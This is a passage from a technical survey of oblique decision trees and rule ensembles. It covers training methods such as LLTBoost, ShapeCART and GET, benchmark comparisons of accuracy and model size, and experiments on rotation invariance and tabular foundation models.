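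This gives one candidate of each size, and LLTBoost picks the one with the lowest loss on held-out cases, so it picks a shorter rule if the extra weights only fitted noise. With a size limit of five, learning a rule takes at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 bisection searches. The running time grows in proportion to the number of cases and, at worst, to the square of the number of attributes.

The search still doesn't cover every combination. The program builds each larger rule from the best one it found at the previous size, and it never removes an attribute from a condition. If the best rule at size two uses the oblique condition, the program won't try a rule made of three threshold conditions.

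A rule that Behzadimanesh and colleagues print for the iris flower data shows the result. Every flower starts with −4.54 points for being a versicolor, and gains 6.84 if it meets three conditions, in centimetres:

- 0.86 × petal length − sepal width is at least −0.5
- petal width is at most 1.8
- petal length is at most 5.2

The predicted probability rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent when all three conditions hold. The rule has four non-zero weights, two of them in the oblique condition. That condition excludes the species setosa, whose petals are much shorter than those of the other two species, so "petal length is at least 2.5" would exclude it using only one attribute. The method makes oblique conditions sparse, but it doesn't guarantee that they are necessary.

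The weights are also hard to use in mental arithmetic. Behzadimanesh and colleagues suggest restricting them to whole numbers from −5 to 5, as some scoring systems do, but leave this for later work.

### Learning a curve on one attribute

Upadhya and Cohen call the one-attribute curves in their trees shape functions. Their program, ShapeCART, learns the function for each attribute in two stages.

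For each attribute, ShapeCART first grows a small CART tree on that attribute alone, which cuts its range into intervals. For the lender's debt attribute, the cuts might fall at 1,000 and 15,000. Then it assigns each interval to the left or right branch. If the approval rates in the three intervals are 20, 90 and 10 per cent, the middle interval goes to one branch and the outer two go to the other. With many intervals, there are too many assignments to try, so ShapeCART moves one interval at a time and keeps any move that reduces the impurity. It then uses the attribute whose split has the lowest impurity.

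One possible starting point is the first cut of the small tree, which is the best single threshold on that attribute. Each move can only improve on it. Upadhya and Cohen use this to prove that a ShapeCART node reduces impurity at least as much as a CART node would on the same cases. The proof covers one node at a time and does not imply that the finished tree is more accurate.

They also prove that a shape function can save any number of nodes. If the correct answer alternates between yes and no along one attribute, a threshold tree needs a split at every change, while a single shape function can represent them all. The number of intervals stays the same, so the reader still has to follow every change, but on one plot instead of across several branches.

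For functions of two attributes, the small inner tree uses oblique splits on the pair. Fitting every pair would be slow, so the program first combines the branches of the one-attribute functions and keeps only the pairs where this reduces impurity most. An extra penalty favours a single attribute unless the pair is clearly better. In Upadhya and Cohen's method, TAO can then refit the finished tree, with a shape function at each node instead of a linear classifier.

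### Exact solvers, gradients and Newton's method

On small data sets, a program can find an oblique tree that is provably the best within set limits. *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with (Max)SAT* (Avellaneda, 2025) limits the tree's depth and allows at most two attributes per split. It translates the problem into true-or-false statements about which attributes each node uses and which branch each case takes. A MaxSAT solver then satisfies as many of the statements about correct classification as possible.

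With two attributes, the cases are points on a graph, and Avellaneda proves a geometric test for whether a straight line can separate two groups of them. The solver only has to find groups that pass this test, so the encoding doesn't contain the weights. A separate step then draws the line with the widest gap on either side. The resulting tree is optimal for the training cases but not necessarily the most accurate on new ones. Avellaneda's real data sets had fewer than 2,000 cases.

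Gradient descent can handle larger problems by adjusting every split at once, but it usually requires a compromise. Many programs train a fuzzy tree and convert its splits to hard ones at the end, which reduces accuracy. Others predict with hard splits but treat them as smooth to compute the gradient, so the updates don't quite match the tree. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) avoids both problems by writing a hard oblique tree as an equivalent neural network. The network's highest output always belongs to the class the tree would predict, so ordinary gradient descent trains the tree directly. For numerical predictions, the method starts by combining several leaves for each case and gradually reduces the number to one. Every node has a weight for every attribute, so the splits are not sparse.

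Training a whole model at once has not always produced a smaller one. The 2025 LLTBoost paper compared LLTBoost with a method that trains a whole rule ensemble as a neural network and then rounds it into rules. On all ten data sets, that method needed larger ensembles than LLTBoost to reach the same error.

For numerical outcomes, *Hinge Regression Tree* (Li, Lin and Xu, 2026) gets the split from two linear formulas. Suppose one formula predicts that every applicant will repay 90 per cent of a loan. The other takes income minus twice the debt and predicts 50 per cent plus 4 points for each thousand dollars of that amount. If the model always uses the lower prediction, predicted repayment rises with that amount and levels off at 90 per cent. The formulas agree where income minus twice the debt is $10,000, and this line becomes the oblique split.

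The program finds the two formulas by assigning each case to the formula that currently applies, refitting both by least squares, and repeating. Li and colleagues show that this is a form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error to choose each step. With a suitable step size, the error at the node falls steadily and converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible value. Because the two predictions meet at the boundary, the method suits a change of slope better than a sudden jump, such as a lender's cut-off between approval and refusal.

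## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy and model size

On real data, a single oblique rule can sometimes replace several threshold rules. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* gives an example in which models classify banknotes as genuine or forged using two attributes, the variance and skewness of a processed image of each note. Both attributes are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each model adds up points, and the sign of the total determines the class.

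| Model | Starting score | Rules |
|---|---:|---|
| Threshold rules | +1.46 | −4.58 if variance is at least 0.295; −12.7 if skewness is at least 0.975 and variance is between −0.918 and 0.295 |
| Oblique rule | +1.79 | −3.85 if 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness is at least −0.28 |

The threshold rules form a rough staircase along the oblique rule's slanted line, and the two models disagree about some notes near that line. A note that is average on both attributes gets a total of 1.46 from the threshold rules and −2.06 from the oblique rule.

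The paper's complexity score is the sum of a model's rules, conditions and non-zero weights. The threshold model has two rules and four conditions, because the range for variance takes two. Each condition has one weight, so the score is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The oblique model scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The score does not include the extra effort of mental arithmetic.

### Rule ensembles at three levels of accuracy

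In a September 2026 study, Behzadimanesh and colleagues compared LLTBoost with ordinary boosting of threshold rules on 14 data sets. In each of 15 repetitions, they trained the models on a random sample of up to 3,000 cases and tested them on cases outside that sample.

They measured risk by squared error for numerical outcomes and by log loss for classes. Log loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. They divided each model's risk by that of a baseline model that makes the same prediction for everyone. For a numerical outcome, a risk 75 per cent below the baseline means the model explains about 75 per cent of the variance.

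The table shows the median complexity of the smallest ensemble that reached each target. A dash means the median run did not reach the target with a complexity of 100 or less.

| Data | 25% cut: threshold | 25% cut: oblique | 50% cut: threshold | 50% cut: oblique | 75% cut: threshold | 75% cut: oblique |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris | 8 | 9 | 24 | 12 | 89 | 32 |
| Liver | – | – | – | – | – | – |
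| Diabetes | 16 | 7 | – | – | – | – |
| Breast cancer | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | – | 9 |
| Banknote | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Red wine | 38 | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Car price | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Friedman 1 (simulated) | 12 | 6 | 26 | 13 | 80 | 59 |
| Friedman 2 (simulated) | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| Friedman 3 (simulated) | 7 | 5 | 14 | 13 | – | 84 |
| Magic | 29 | 13 | – | – | – | – |
| Adult | 28 | 7 | – | – | – | – |
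| Voice | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Housing price | 5 | 7 | 38 | 20 | – | – |

At the 25 per cent target, oblique ensembles were smaller on seven data sets and threshold ensembles on six. The count was seven to two at 50 per cent and seven to one at 75 per cent. The change is clearest in the banknote data, where one threshold condition is enough for a 25 per cent cut, but a 75 per cent cut takes a threshold model with a complexity of 35, compared with 5 for the oblique model.

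The low targets slightly understate what LLTBoost can do, because its first rule is often larger and more accurate than they require, although it can also learn a plain threshold rule. On the voice data, for example, a model with a complexity of 7 meets all three targets.

The choice of risk also affects the results. On the breast-cancer data, oblique ensembles reach the 75 per cent target for log loss at a complexity of 9, while threshold ensembles miss it. Both kinds cut classification errors by 75 per cent at similar complexities, 7 for threshold ensembles and 6 for oblique ones. The two kinds of model classify similarly here, but the oblique model gives better probabilities.

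With a budget of 50, the oblique ensembles had a lower median test risk on 12 of the 14 data sets. They tied on iris and were slightly worse on Friedman 2. The typical advantage was 6 or 7 percentage points of the baseline risk, and the largest was 16 points, on the banknote data.

The 2025 LLTBoost paper reported a more uniform result. Oblique ensembles reached the target risk with lower complexity than boosted threshold rules on all ten data sets, and with less than half the complexity on eight. The main target for each data set was the average test risk of the threshold ensembles across all their sizes. A single target can't show whether the advantage reverses at lower accuracy.

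The voice data show how much the target error rate matters. The two classes are equally common, so cutting errors by 75 per cent means an error rate of about 12.5 per cent. In the 2026 study, reaching that rate took a complexity of 3 with threshold rules and 7 with oblique ones. In the 2025 paper, which used at most 500 training cases, reaching an error rate of 5 per cent took a complexity of 52 with threshold rules and 4 with oblique ones.

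The figure of 52 also depends on the program that learned the threshold rules. The 2025 paper tested a second program, DR-Net, which uses a neural network to learn threshold rules and reached the same error rate with a model size of 13. On breast cancer, the median run of boosted threshold rules did not reach the target error rate, while DR-Net reached it at size 20 and the oblique ensemble at size 10. The oblique ensembles are still smaller than the models from the better threshold program on all five classification data sets, but the gap is narrower on liver (7 for the oblique ensemble against 8) and magic (6 against 9).

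### Smaller scores and harder arithmetic

For Californian house prices, Behzadimanesh and colleagues print two ensembles that each cut the risk by at least half. The threshold ensemble has five rules and a complexity of 33. Its conditions are of the form "median income is at least 5.11" (in tens of thousands of dollars) and "latitude is at least 37.8". The oblique ensemble has two rules and a complexity of 15. Its first rule raises the predicted price if

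0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02.

The last two terms make geographical sense, although the formula looks arbitrary. They add up to about 82 in both San Francisco and Los Angeles and to 80.7 in Fresno, which is inland. The median income needed to meet the condition is therefore roughly $25,000 lower near the coast. California's coast runs diagonally across the map, so thresholds on latitude and longitude can follow it only in steps. Readers who work this out learn something about house prices, but few would see it from the formula alone.

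Whether the oblique ensemble is simpler depends on how heavily the complexity measure counts arithmetic. The ensemble has ten non-zero weights, all in oblique conditions. If each counted for 2.8 points instead of one, its complexity would rise to 33, the same as the threshold ensemble's. On the banknote data, where a complexity of 5 means in effect one condition with three weights, each weight would have to count for 11 points to erase the advantage at the 75 per cent target. On breast cancer, where the oblique ensemble leads by 6 against 7, almost any increase in the points per weight would erase the advantage.

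Behzadimanesh and colleagues leave the question of how much an oblique split should add to a model's complexity to research with people. Their results therefore establish that oblique ensembles are often smaller at the same accuracy, but support the claim that they are easier to use only where the difference in size is large.

### When logistic regression does as well

If one slanted line separates the classes, a tree or rule ensemble may be unnecessary. Like an oblique split, logistic regression computes a weighted sum, and it is older, faster and easier to train than any oblique tree. Neither LLTBoost study tests it, but Good and colleagues did in 2023, on nine of the most viewed data sets in a public repository. The table shows accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation, with the average number of splits in brackets. The oblique trees are the versions with hard splits.

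| Data | Cases | Logistic regression | Threshold tree | Oblique tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wine | 178 | 98.3% | 90.4% (8.5) | 98.3% (2.0) |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 97.4% | 93.5% (13.0) | 97.2% (1.3) |
| Heart disease | 303 | 82.2% | 70.7% (13.9) | 81.2% (19.4) |
| Iris | 150 | 96.0% | 94.7% (6.4) | 96.0% (7.6) |
| Dry beans | 13,611 | 92.5% | 91.2% (99.8) | 91.3% (45.8) |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 92.6% | 97.7% (95.3) | 99.2% (29.0) |
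| Sonar | 208 | 75.5% | 73.5% (14.1) | 79.9% (3.9) |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 87.5% | 89.2% (15.5) | 92.0% (5.5) |
| Pen-written digits | 10,992 | 95.2% | 96.4% (320) | 97.6% (240) |

The oblique tree was more accurate than the threshold tree on all nine datasets, though only by a tenth of a percentage point on dry beans. It also had fewer splits on seven of them. Good and colleagues present these results as evidence for learning features along with the tree.

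On the first five data sets, however, logistic regression was at least as accurate as the oblique tree. The breast-cancer trees averaged 1.3 splits, so most of them were a single linear classifier. Wine has three classes, so any tree needs at least two splits to separate them, and the oblique trees used exactly two. Restricting a single tree to threshold splits lost nearly eight percentage points of accuracy on wine and almost four on breast cancer, but these results don't show any benefit from combining several oblique splits. The oblique trees may still be shorter to read than the logistic regression, since their training favours sparse weights.

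The pattern changes on the last four data sets. In the car data, the task is to predict each car's rating from categorical attributes such as price and safety. Logistic regression is five points less accurate than the threshold tree, presumably because the effect of one attribute depends on the others. The oblique tree is more accurate than both and uses fewer than a third as many splits as the threshold tree. On sonar echoes and radar returns from the ionosphere, oblique trees with only a few splits are three to six points more accurate than both simpler models. Large ensembles of threshold trees were more accurate still on these two data sets, at 88.0 and 94.3 per cent.

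Single linear splits also account for some of the best results in *RO-FIGS* (Matjašec, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025), a study of 22 data sets with two classes. Its method adds up the predictions of a few oblique trees. On a diabetes data set, it produced one tree with one split every time, on a weighted sum of glucose, age and body-mass index. This rule was more accurate than all ten main competitors, including random forests and a neural network. The method also chose a single split for heart disease and for kc2, a data set on software defects, and again came first. Logistic regression was not among the competitors, so the study can't show whether it would have done as well.

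### Oblique splits or better optimisation

New oblique methods usually come with new training procedures, so a comparison with CART measures the combined effect of the splits and the training. Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, provide some of the evidence needed to separate the two effects. They tested single trees on 16 regression data sets of 1,503 to 16,599 cases. The table shows the average percentage of variance explained on new cases.

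| Method | Splits | Training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Best depth by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CART | threshold | one split at a time | 46.5 | 58.6 | 69.1 | 74.2 |
| OC1 | oblique | one split at a time | 48.2 | 59.8 | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| GradTree | threshold | all splits together | 38.5 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| GET | oblique | all splits together | 70.2 | 77.9 | 78.6 | 81.8 |

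At depth 2, where a tree has at most four leaves, replacing CART's threshold splits with OC1's greedy oblique splits raises accuracy by less than two points. GET, Mao and Cao's own method, trains all the oblique splits together and adds another 22 points. With the depth tuned, OC1 is less accurate than CART, so oblique splits alone did not improve these trees.

Joint training alone did not help either, since GradTree does worse than CART at every depth. But GradTree uses an approximate gradient that may lead it to poor solutions, so its results don't rule out a large gain from better joint training of threshold trees. The table has no strong, jointly trained threshold tree to compare with GET, so the results don't show how much of the 24-point gap comes from the splits and how much from the training.

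Mao and Cao also compared oblique trees that differed only in how they were trained. GET replaces each hard split with a smooth curve when computing gradients, and gradually makes the curve steeper. At depth 2, trees trained with the standard curve throughout explained 55.2 per cent of the variance in the training cases, compared with 71.8 per cent for the full procedure and 47.3 per cent for CART. Most of the improvement over CART therefore came from the training procedure rather than from the use of oblique splits alone.

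Panda and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed how they trained their regression trees. With the earlier procedure, their oblique trees were less accurate than TAO's on 60 per cent of the benchmarks, by 5 per cent on average. With the new one they were more accurate on 80 per cent, by 3 per cent on average. Neither change gave the trees a more expressive kind of split.

The *RO-FIGS* study allows a closer comparison between threshold and oblique splits. FIGS grows a few threshold trees and adds their predictions. RO-FIGS modifies it to split on weighted sums of randomly chosen attributes. It also drops FIGS's limit of 20 splits and stops when further splits improve the model too little. Matjašec and colleagues found that RO-FIGS had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) than FIGS on 20 of the 22 data sets, with a median gain of about 3.7 percentage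 points.

With the 20-split limit restored, RO-FIGS still beat FIGS on 18 data sets, but the median gain fell to 2.8 points. This suggests that oblique splits produced most of the typical gain, although the methods also differ in how they choose attributes. The stopping rule matters more for some data sets. On kc2, RO-FIGS beat FIGS by 4.8 points without the limit and lost by 4.9 points with it.

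The largest gain was on Monks-2, an artificial problem where the answer is yes when exactly two of six attributes take their first value. RO-FIGS scored 99.5 per cent with about 12 splits, while FIGS scored 63.7 per cent. Weighted sums suit this counting condition well, which is like the checklists in the proofs about size. An ordinary threshold tree without FIGS's limit scored 94.6 per cent with about 44 splits, so much of FIGS's deficit on this problem came from the limit.

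Matjašec and colleagues found that oblique trees trained one split at a time did worse than ordinary threshold trees when used singly, but better in large ensembles. They ranked all 11 methods on each data set, with 11 as the best rank. The single oblique trees had an average rank of 4.3, compared with 5.3 for single threshold trees. Ensembles of the oblique trees averaged 7.8, compared with 6.1 for random forests. Averaging many trees reduces the damage from a badly chosen split, which may be why oblique splits helped the ensembles but not the single trees.

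Behzadimanesh and colleagues included a similar control in their 2026 study of rule ensembles. Besides LLTBoost, they tested a method that grows forests of oblique trees and selects a few rules from them. At the 75 per cent target, its ensembles were smaller than boosted threshold ensembles on four data sets, all classification tasks, but did worse on three, all regression tasks. For car prices, the median run of the selected oblique rules did not reach the target within a complexity of 100, while the threshold rules reached it at 19 and LLTBoost's oblique rules at 16. Oblique rules can therefore do worse than well-chosen threshold rules when the search for them is poor.

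More flexible splits may provide some of their benefit without combining attributes in a weighted sum. Upadhya and Cohen report that trees applying a curve to a single attribute at each node were more accurate and more compact than threshold trees across a range of data sets. Where the curved splits do better, the threshold tree's weakness was having to test the same attribute repeatedly.

More computing time can also improve accuracy. Chi (2025), in *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits*, analyses a search that draws random sparse splits, grows a tree, then repeats with the splits the tree used plus new ones. If the target requires splits on s of the p attributes, the paper's guarantee holds only if running time grows at least in proportion to the number of ways to choose s attributes. With 100 attributes there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Two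 methods with the same kind of split can differ in accuracy because one searched for longer.

At depth 12, GET took about 9,400 seconds to train, compared with 0.08 seconds for CART. With the depth tuned, it came within 0.2 percentage points of a random forest, which explained 81.9 per cent of the variance. But the average GET tree had 477 splits with about 14 weights each. This is far smaller than a forest with 820,000 splits, but still much too large for anyone to follow as a whole.

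### Small samples, tuning and the choice of data

Several of the accuracy differences in these tables amount to only a few cases. In Good and colleagues' results, the oblique tree correctly classifies two more of the 150 iris flowers than the threshold tree does, and logistic regression correctly classifies three more of the 303 heart disease patients than the oblique tree does. The wine result is more reliable because the gap is larger, with about 17 errors for the threshold tree and three for the oblique tree.

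The 2026 rule-ensemble study doesn't show oblique splits fitting noise more readily than threshold rules on two small datasets, although one would expect this with little data. On the liver data, which have 345 cases, the threshold ensembles averaged 70 per cent of the baseline risk on training cases and 100 per cent on test cases, no better than making the same prediction for everyone. The oblique ensembles averaged 78 per cent on training cases and 94 per cent on test cases. On diabetes, with 442 cases, the two fitted the training data about equally well, but the test risk was 72 per cent for threshold rules and 61 per cent for oblique rules.

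LLTBoost's advantage on small data sets could come from its search procedure, its oblique conditions, or both. It uses held-out cases to decide how long each rule should be, while the competing program adds threshold conditions greedily. Behzadimanesh and colleagues did not test LLTBoost's search with every condition restricted to one attribute. That test would show how much of the advantage comes from the oblique conditions.

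Deep oblique trees can overfit. When Mao and Cao increased GET's depth from 8 to 12, the variance explained rose by 5 points on the training cases and fell by 6.6 on new ones. CART lost 1.9 points on new cases over the same range. Choosing the depth by cross-validation avoids the most severe overfitting.

Tuning can shift a comparison by more than the effect under study. Behzadimanesh and colleagues also report results for which they used the test data to choose the penalty on the rules' points. Threshold ensembles then reach the 75 per cent target on breast cancer with a size of 69, after missing it in the main results. The oblique ensembles also improve, and at the 25 per cent target, threshold rules are smaller on three data sets instead of six.

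Matjašec and colleagues state in the main text of their RO-FIGS paper that they chose each method's settings on validation data, but an appendix describes the chosen RO-FIGS settings as those that performed best on the test data. If the appendix is right, the reported accuracies are too favourable to RO-FIGS. This matters because RO-FIGS has only a small lead over CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. The average ranks are 8.8 and 8.5, and the difference is not statistically significant.

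A version of GET with a linear formula in each leaf explained 2 points more variance than random forests on average, but it won on eight of the 16 data sets, and the p-value was 0.127, above the 0.1 limit Mao and Cao had set themselves. They still describe it as outperforming random forests.

The choice of data sets probably favours oblique splits somewhat. Behzadimanesh and colleagues selected data with mainly numerical attributes, which suit weighted sums best. The studies also share data sets. The LLTBoost papers, the table by Good and colleagues and the *RO-FIGS* study all include the same 569 breast-cancer cases, which one weighted sum is almost enough to classify, so the good results for oblique splits on these cases are not independent.

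The results were different for data with many more attributes. The two datasets with the most attributes in the *RO-FIGS* study have 419 and 503 after categories are converted to yes/no attributes. On these datasets, RO-FIGS used an average of 46 and 50 attributes per split and had a balanced accuracy of 72.9 and 65.4 per cent. FIGS, with one attribute per split and at most 20 splits, scored 72.6 and 65.5 per cent.

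## Rotation experiments: when the original attributes are the right ones

Oblique splits may have brought no clear gain on the two widest data sets in the RO-FIGS study because the recorded attributes were already good directions to split along. Researchers test this idea by rotating the data, which mixes the attributes without losing information. They then retrain the models and see which ones get worse.

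### What a rotation does to each kind of model

Suppose the lender measures income and debt in standard deviations from their averages. Turning the graph by 30 degrees replaces them with two new columns:

u = 0.87 × income + 0.5 × debt

v = −0.5 × income + 0.87 × debt

Rotation preserves the distance between every pair of applicants, and reversing it recovers both attributes exactly. But the condition "income is at least average" becomes "0.87u − 0.5v is at least 0", which is an oblique split. A tree that can only set thresholds on u and v has to approximate it with a staircase-shaped boundary. With many attributes, a random rotation makes every new column a weighted mix of all the original ones.

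A learning method is *rotationally invariant* if rotating the training and test cases together never changes its predictions. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) lists several such methods, including ordinary logistic regression, most support vector machines, and neural networks that start from suitably random weights. Threshold trees are not invariant, and neither is the kind of logistic regression LLTBoost uses, which has an L1 penalty that penalizes the absolute size of each weight. An oblique tree that always found the best split in any direction would be invariant if it broke ties without favouring a direction, because a rotation doesn't change which groups of cases a flat boundary can separate.

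### The 2022 experiments

In 2022 large ensembles of threshold trees were still the most accurate models for most tabular data sets. To find out why, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, collected 45 data sets and compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks. They trained on at most 10,000 cases in the main comparison and tried about 400 settings of each model on each data set. The tree ensembles performed better however long the search for settings ran.

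The rotation test used the 15 classification data sets with only numerical attributes, on subjects such as credit records, electricity prices and simulated particle collisions. Every attribute was first rescaled to a bell curve so that none would dominate the mixture because of its units. Before rotation, the tree ensembles were the most accurate, followed by the FT Transformer (a network that starts by processing each attribute separately) and then the Resnet, a plainer network. Rotation reversed this order, because the Resnet's accuracy did not change and all the other models lost accuracy.

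Uninformative attributes explain part of the loss. Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked the attributes by importance and removed the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even without half of the attributes, and trees trained only on the discarded half did poorly, so most of those attributes were close to useless, not just duplicates. Removing them narrowed the gap between the Resnet and the trees, while adding columns of random numbers widened it. A threshold tree can ignore a useless column, but a rotation mixes useful and useless attributes in every column. If half of the attributes are noise, noise makes up about half of each new column on average. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half before rotating, the rotation reduced the trees' accuracy by less.

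*Back To The Roots* (2023) repeated the test in particle physics, on attributes that physicists had chosen for their physical meaning. It found that, with three columns of noise added, boosted trees did no better than chance after a rotation.

### Why irrelevant attributes cost invariant learners more data

Ng proved in 2004 that rotationally invariant learners handle irrelevant attributes poorly. For any such learner, any number of attributes d and any target error ε below 1/8, there is a problem in which the label depends on a single threshold condition, "x₁ is at least t", but the learner needs on the order of d/ε cases to reach that error with more than 99 per cent probability.

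1. Oblique splits on d attributes have a VC dimension of d + 1. By a standard result, some oblique target and some distribution of cases therefore require on the order of d/ε cases.
2. Rotate that problem until the target's weights all fall on the first attribute. The target is now a threshold condition.
3. An invariant learner makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so it needs just as many cases for the threshold condition as for the oblique target.

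Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 yes/no attributes, all as random as coin tosses, and one of them always equals the label. A learner that considers one attribute at a time can look for one that matches the label in every training case. After 20 cases, the chance that any of the 999 irrelevant attributes also matches is about one in a thousand. With a million attributes, 30 cases give the same chance.

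Least-squares regression is invariant if it chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. With yes coded as 1 and no as −1, it gets about 56 per cent of new cases right after 20 training cases and 84 per cent after 500, and it needs about 1,000 to identify the attribute exactly. If the labels are noisy, even 1,000 cases are not enough. Warmuth and Amid (2024) proved in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* that, with noisy labels, invariant learners remain worse than simple alternatives after seeing d or more cases.

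In Ng's own experiment, each learner had 100 training cases and up to 1,000 attributes, of which only one mattered. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty kept a very low error throughout. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, which rotation does not change, the error quickly approached 50 per cent.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Ng points out that support vector machines can work well with very many attributes if the gap between the classes is wide compared with the spread of the data. The theorem also does not show any advantage for threshold learners on an oblique target, where their bias toward the original axes is a handicap.

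### From the experiments to readable models

People usually record an attribute because it means something to them, and such attributes often affect the outcome on their own. Grinsztajn and colleagues give age and weight as examples. If this holds for a data set, restricting a model to the recorded attributes makes it more accurate as well as easier to read, because the model wastes less data on directions that don't matter. Marton likewise treats axis-aligned splits as a helpful assumption for tables that mix different kinds of attribute.

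The rotation test supports only the claim that the recorded attributes are better than random mixtures of them. A well-chosen mixture can be better still. In a toy example from Good and colleagues, the classes lie in slanted bands. A threshold tree is large and inaccurate on the original data, but a small one is perfect after the right rotation. Random directions are a poor substitute for oblique splits fitted to the data. *Oblique Bayesian additive regression trees* (2024) found that threshold forests and boosted trees trained on randomly rotated attributes tended to do worse than its own oblique trees.

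The choice of data sets also favoured the original axes. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded as too easy any data set on which logistic regression came within 5 per cent of both a Resnet and boosted trees. That rule removes problems that a single weighted sum nearly solves, where an oblique split helps most. They also used large ensembles of trees, which can follow a slanted boundary in many small steps. A readable tree with ten leaves can't, so it stands to lose more accuracy when the recorded attributes are the wrong ones.

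### Newer models and the original axes

Trees are no longer the most accurate models for tabular data. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets and found that recent neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. The most accurate models are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. They read the labelled cases of a new table and predict the rest without further training. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest version of the model beat the best conventional competitor, a tuned neural network, on 96 per cent of TabArena's test splits. Conventional tuned networks still do best on very large tables and on tables where the test cases come from a later period or a new group.

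These models overtook trees without becoming rotationally invariant. TabPFN-3.5 receives each value partly as a rank among the training values in the same column. Taking logarithms of an attribute preserves these ranks, just as it preserves the splits a threshold condition can make, but a rotation scrambles them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports a more direct test. Plain networks often did worse than trees, but the gap disappeared once the network could learn a separate curve for each attribute. Its decision boundaries then became sharp and parallel to the axes. Robustness to useless attributes has also improved. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), an earlier TabPFN model kept its accuracy on synthetic data as the number of random columns grew.

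(Ignoring the order of the columns is a different property. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) made one such model exactly indifferent to certain reorderings with no loss of accuracy, but reordering leaves each attribute intact.)

*RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that a random rotation improved accuracy on tables that include images or text. A separate network turns each image or text into hundreds of numbers, and principal component analysis condenses these into fewer columns, ordered by how much they vary. The foundation model then rescales every column to the same spread, which inflates the columns that hold mostly noise. Rotating the columns at random beforehand evens out their spread, so the rescaling does little damage.

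With 10 to 100 labelled images per class, rotation raised the AUROC score by 1.9 to 2.8 points on one common image network. AUROC is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking of cases. The gain disappeared above about 1,000 labelled cases. Rotation still helped by 1.5 to 2.2 points when the columns kept their original proportions, so equal spread does not fully explain the gain. Qiao and colleagues' result is compatible with the one from 2022 because they rotated only the computed columns and left the recorded attributes alone. Nobody chose the computed columns for their individual meaning, so mixing them destroyed nothing of value.

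### Sensors, correlated measurements and attributes of convenience

The case for the recorded attributes is weakest when many columns measure the same thing. Suppose 15 thermometers monitor a boiler that runs one degree hotter when faulty, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one degree. If faulty and normal states are equally common, the best threshold on one thermometer is right 69 per cent of the time. A threshold on the average of all 15, which is an oblique split, is right 97 per cent of the time. An additive ensemble that counts one point for each thermometer above the threshold and follows the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, so most of the gain comes from adding up evidence rather than from oblique boundaries.

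Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded data like this, where each column is the same signal from a different sensor, so their results don't apply to it. The sonar and radar data in the benchmark by Good and colleagues are more like this, and on those data oblique trees beat single threshold trees. The particle-physics result supports the opposite conclusion, even though the data come from detectors, because physicists had already converted the readings into meaningful quantities.

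Correlation between two attributes makes single-attribute splits less accurate when the outcome depends on the difference between them. Suppose the lender records each applicant's income this year and last year, both standardised, and wants to know whether the applicant's relative position has improved. If the two incomes were independent, the best threshold on this year's income would be right 75 per cent of the time. With a more realistic correlation of 0.95, it is right only 55 per cent of the time. The oblique split "this year's income is higher than last year's" is always right in both cases. If repayment depends on this year's income alone, the correlation does not reduce the accuracy of a threshold on that income.

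Forests that choose new directions from the data often do better than ordinary ones. Ganaie (2021), in *Oblique and rotation double random forest*, found this on 121 public data sets and on fisheries data. At each node, the methods tested either rotate the attributes or fit an oblique split. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) describes earlier oblique forests as regularly outperforming random forests. As in the RO-FIGS study, gains in large ensembles need not carry over to a single readable tree, but they show that the original axes are often not the best ones to split on.

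Some attributes are in a table only because they were easy to record. A lender's database may hold the year of birth and the year of application, when what matters is the difference between them, the applicant's age. Latitude and longitude are convenient for maps but, as the Californian house prices showed, awkward for describing a coast. In such cases an analyst can often compute the meaningful quantity and still use thresholds. *TabArena* notes that feature engineering of this kind could raise accuracy and change the ranking of models.

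### What sparse oblique splits keep

A sparse oblique split still depends on the original axes. If a split uses two attributes out of ten, a random rotation turns it into one that needs all ten, so a learner limited to two attributes per split is not rotationally invariant. Ng's other main theorem shows that if a logistic model with r attributes predicts well, logistic regression with an L1 penalty can nearly match it using a number of cases that grows only logarithmically with d and at most polynomially with r. A learner of sparse oblique splits therefore keeps much of the protection against irrelevant attributes as long as r is small.

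Some methods also keep plain thresholds available. Chi adds the oblique splits found by the search to the ordinary threshold splits in a random forest to make its accuracy more stable. Good and colleagues suggest leaving the original attributes in the table next to the learned ones, in case the learned ones are less informative.

Sparsity helps less when the evidence is spread over many attributes. In the boiler example, a split on the average of two thermometers is right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for one thermometer and 97 per cent for all 15.

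## Experiments with people: which conditions are easier to learn and apply

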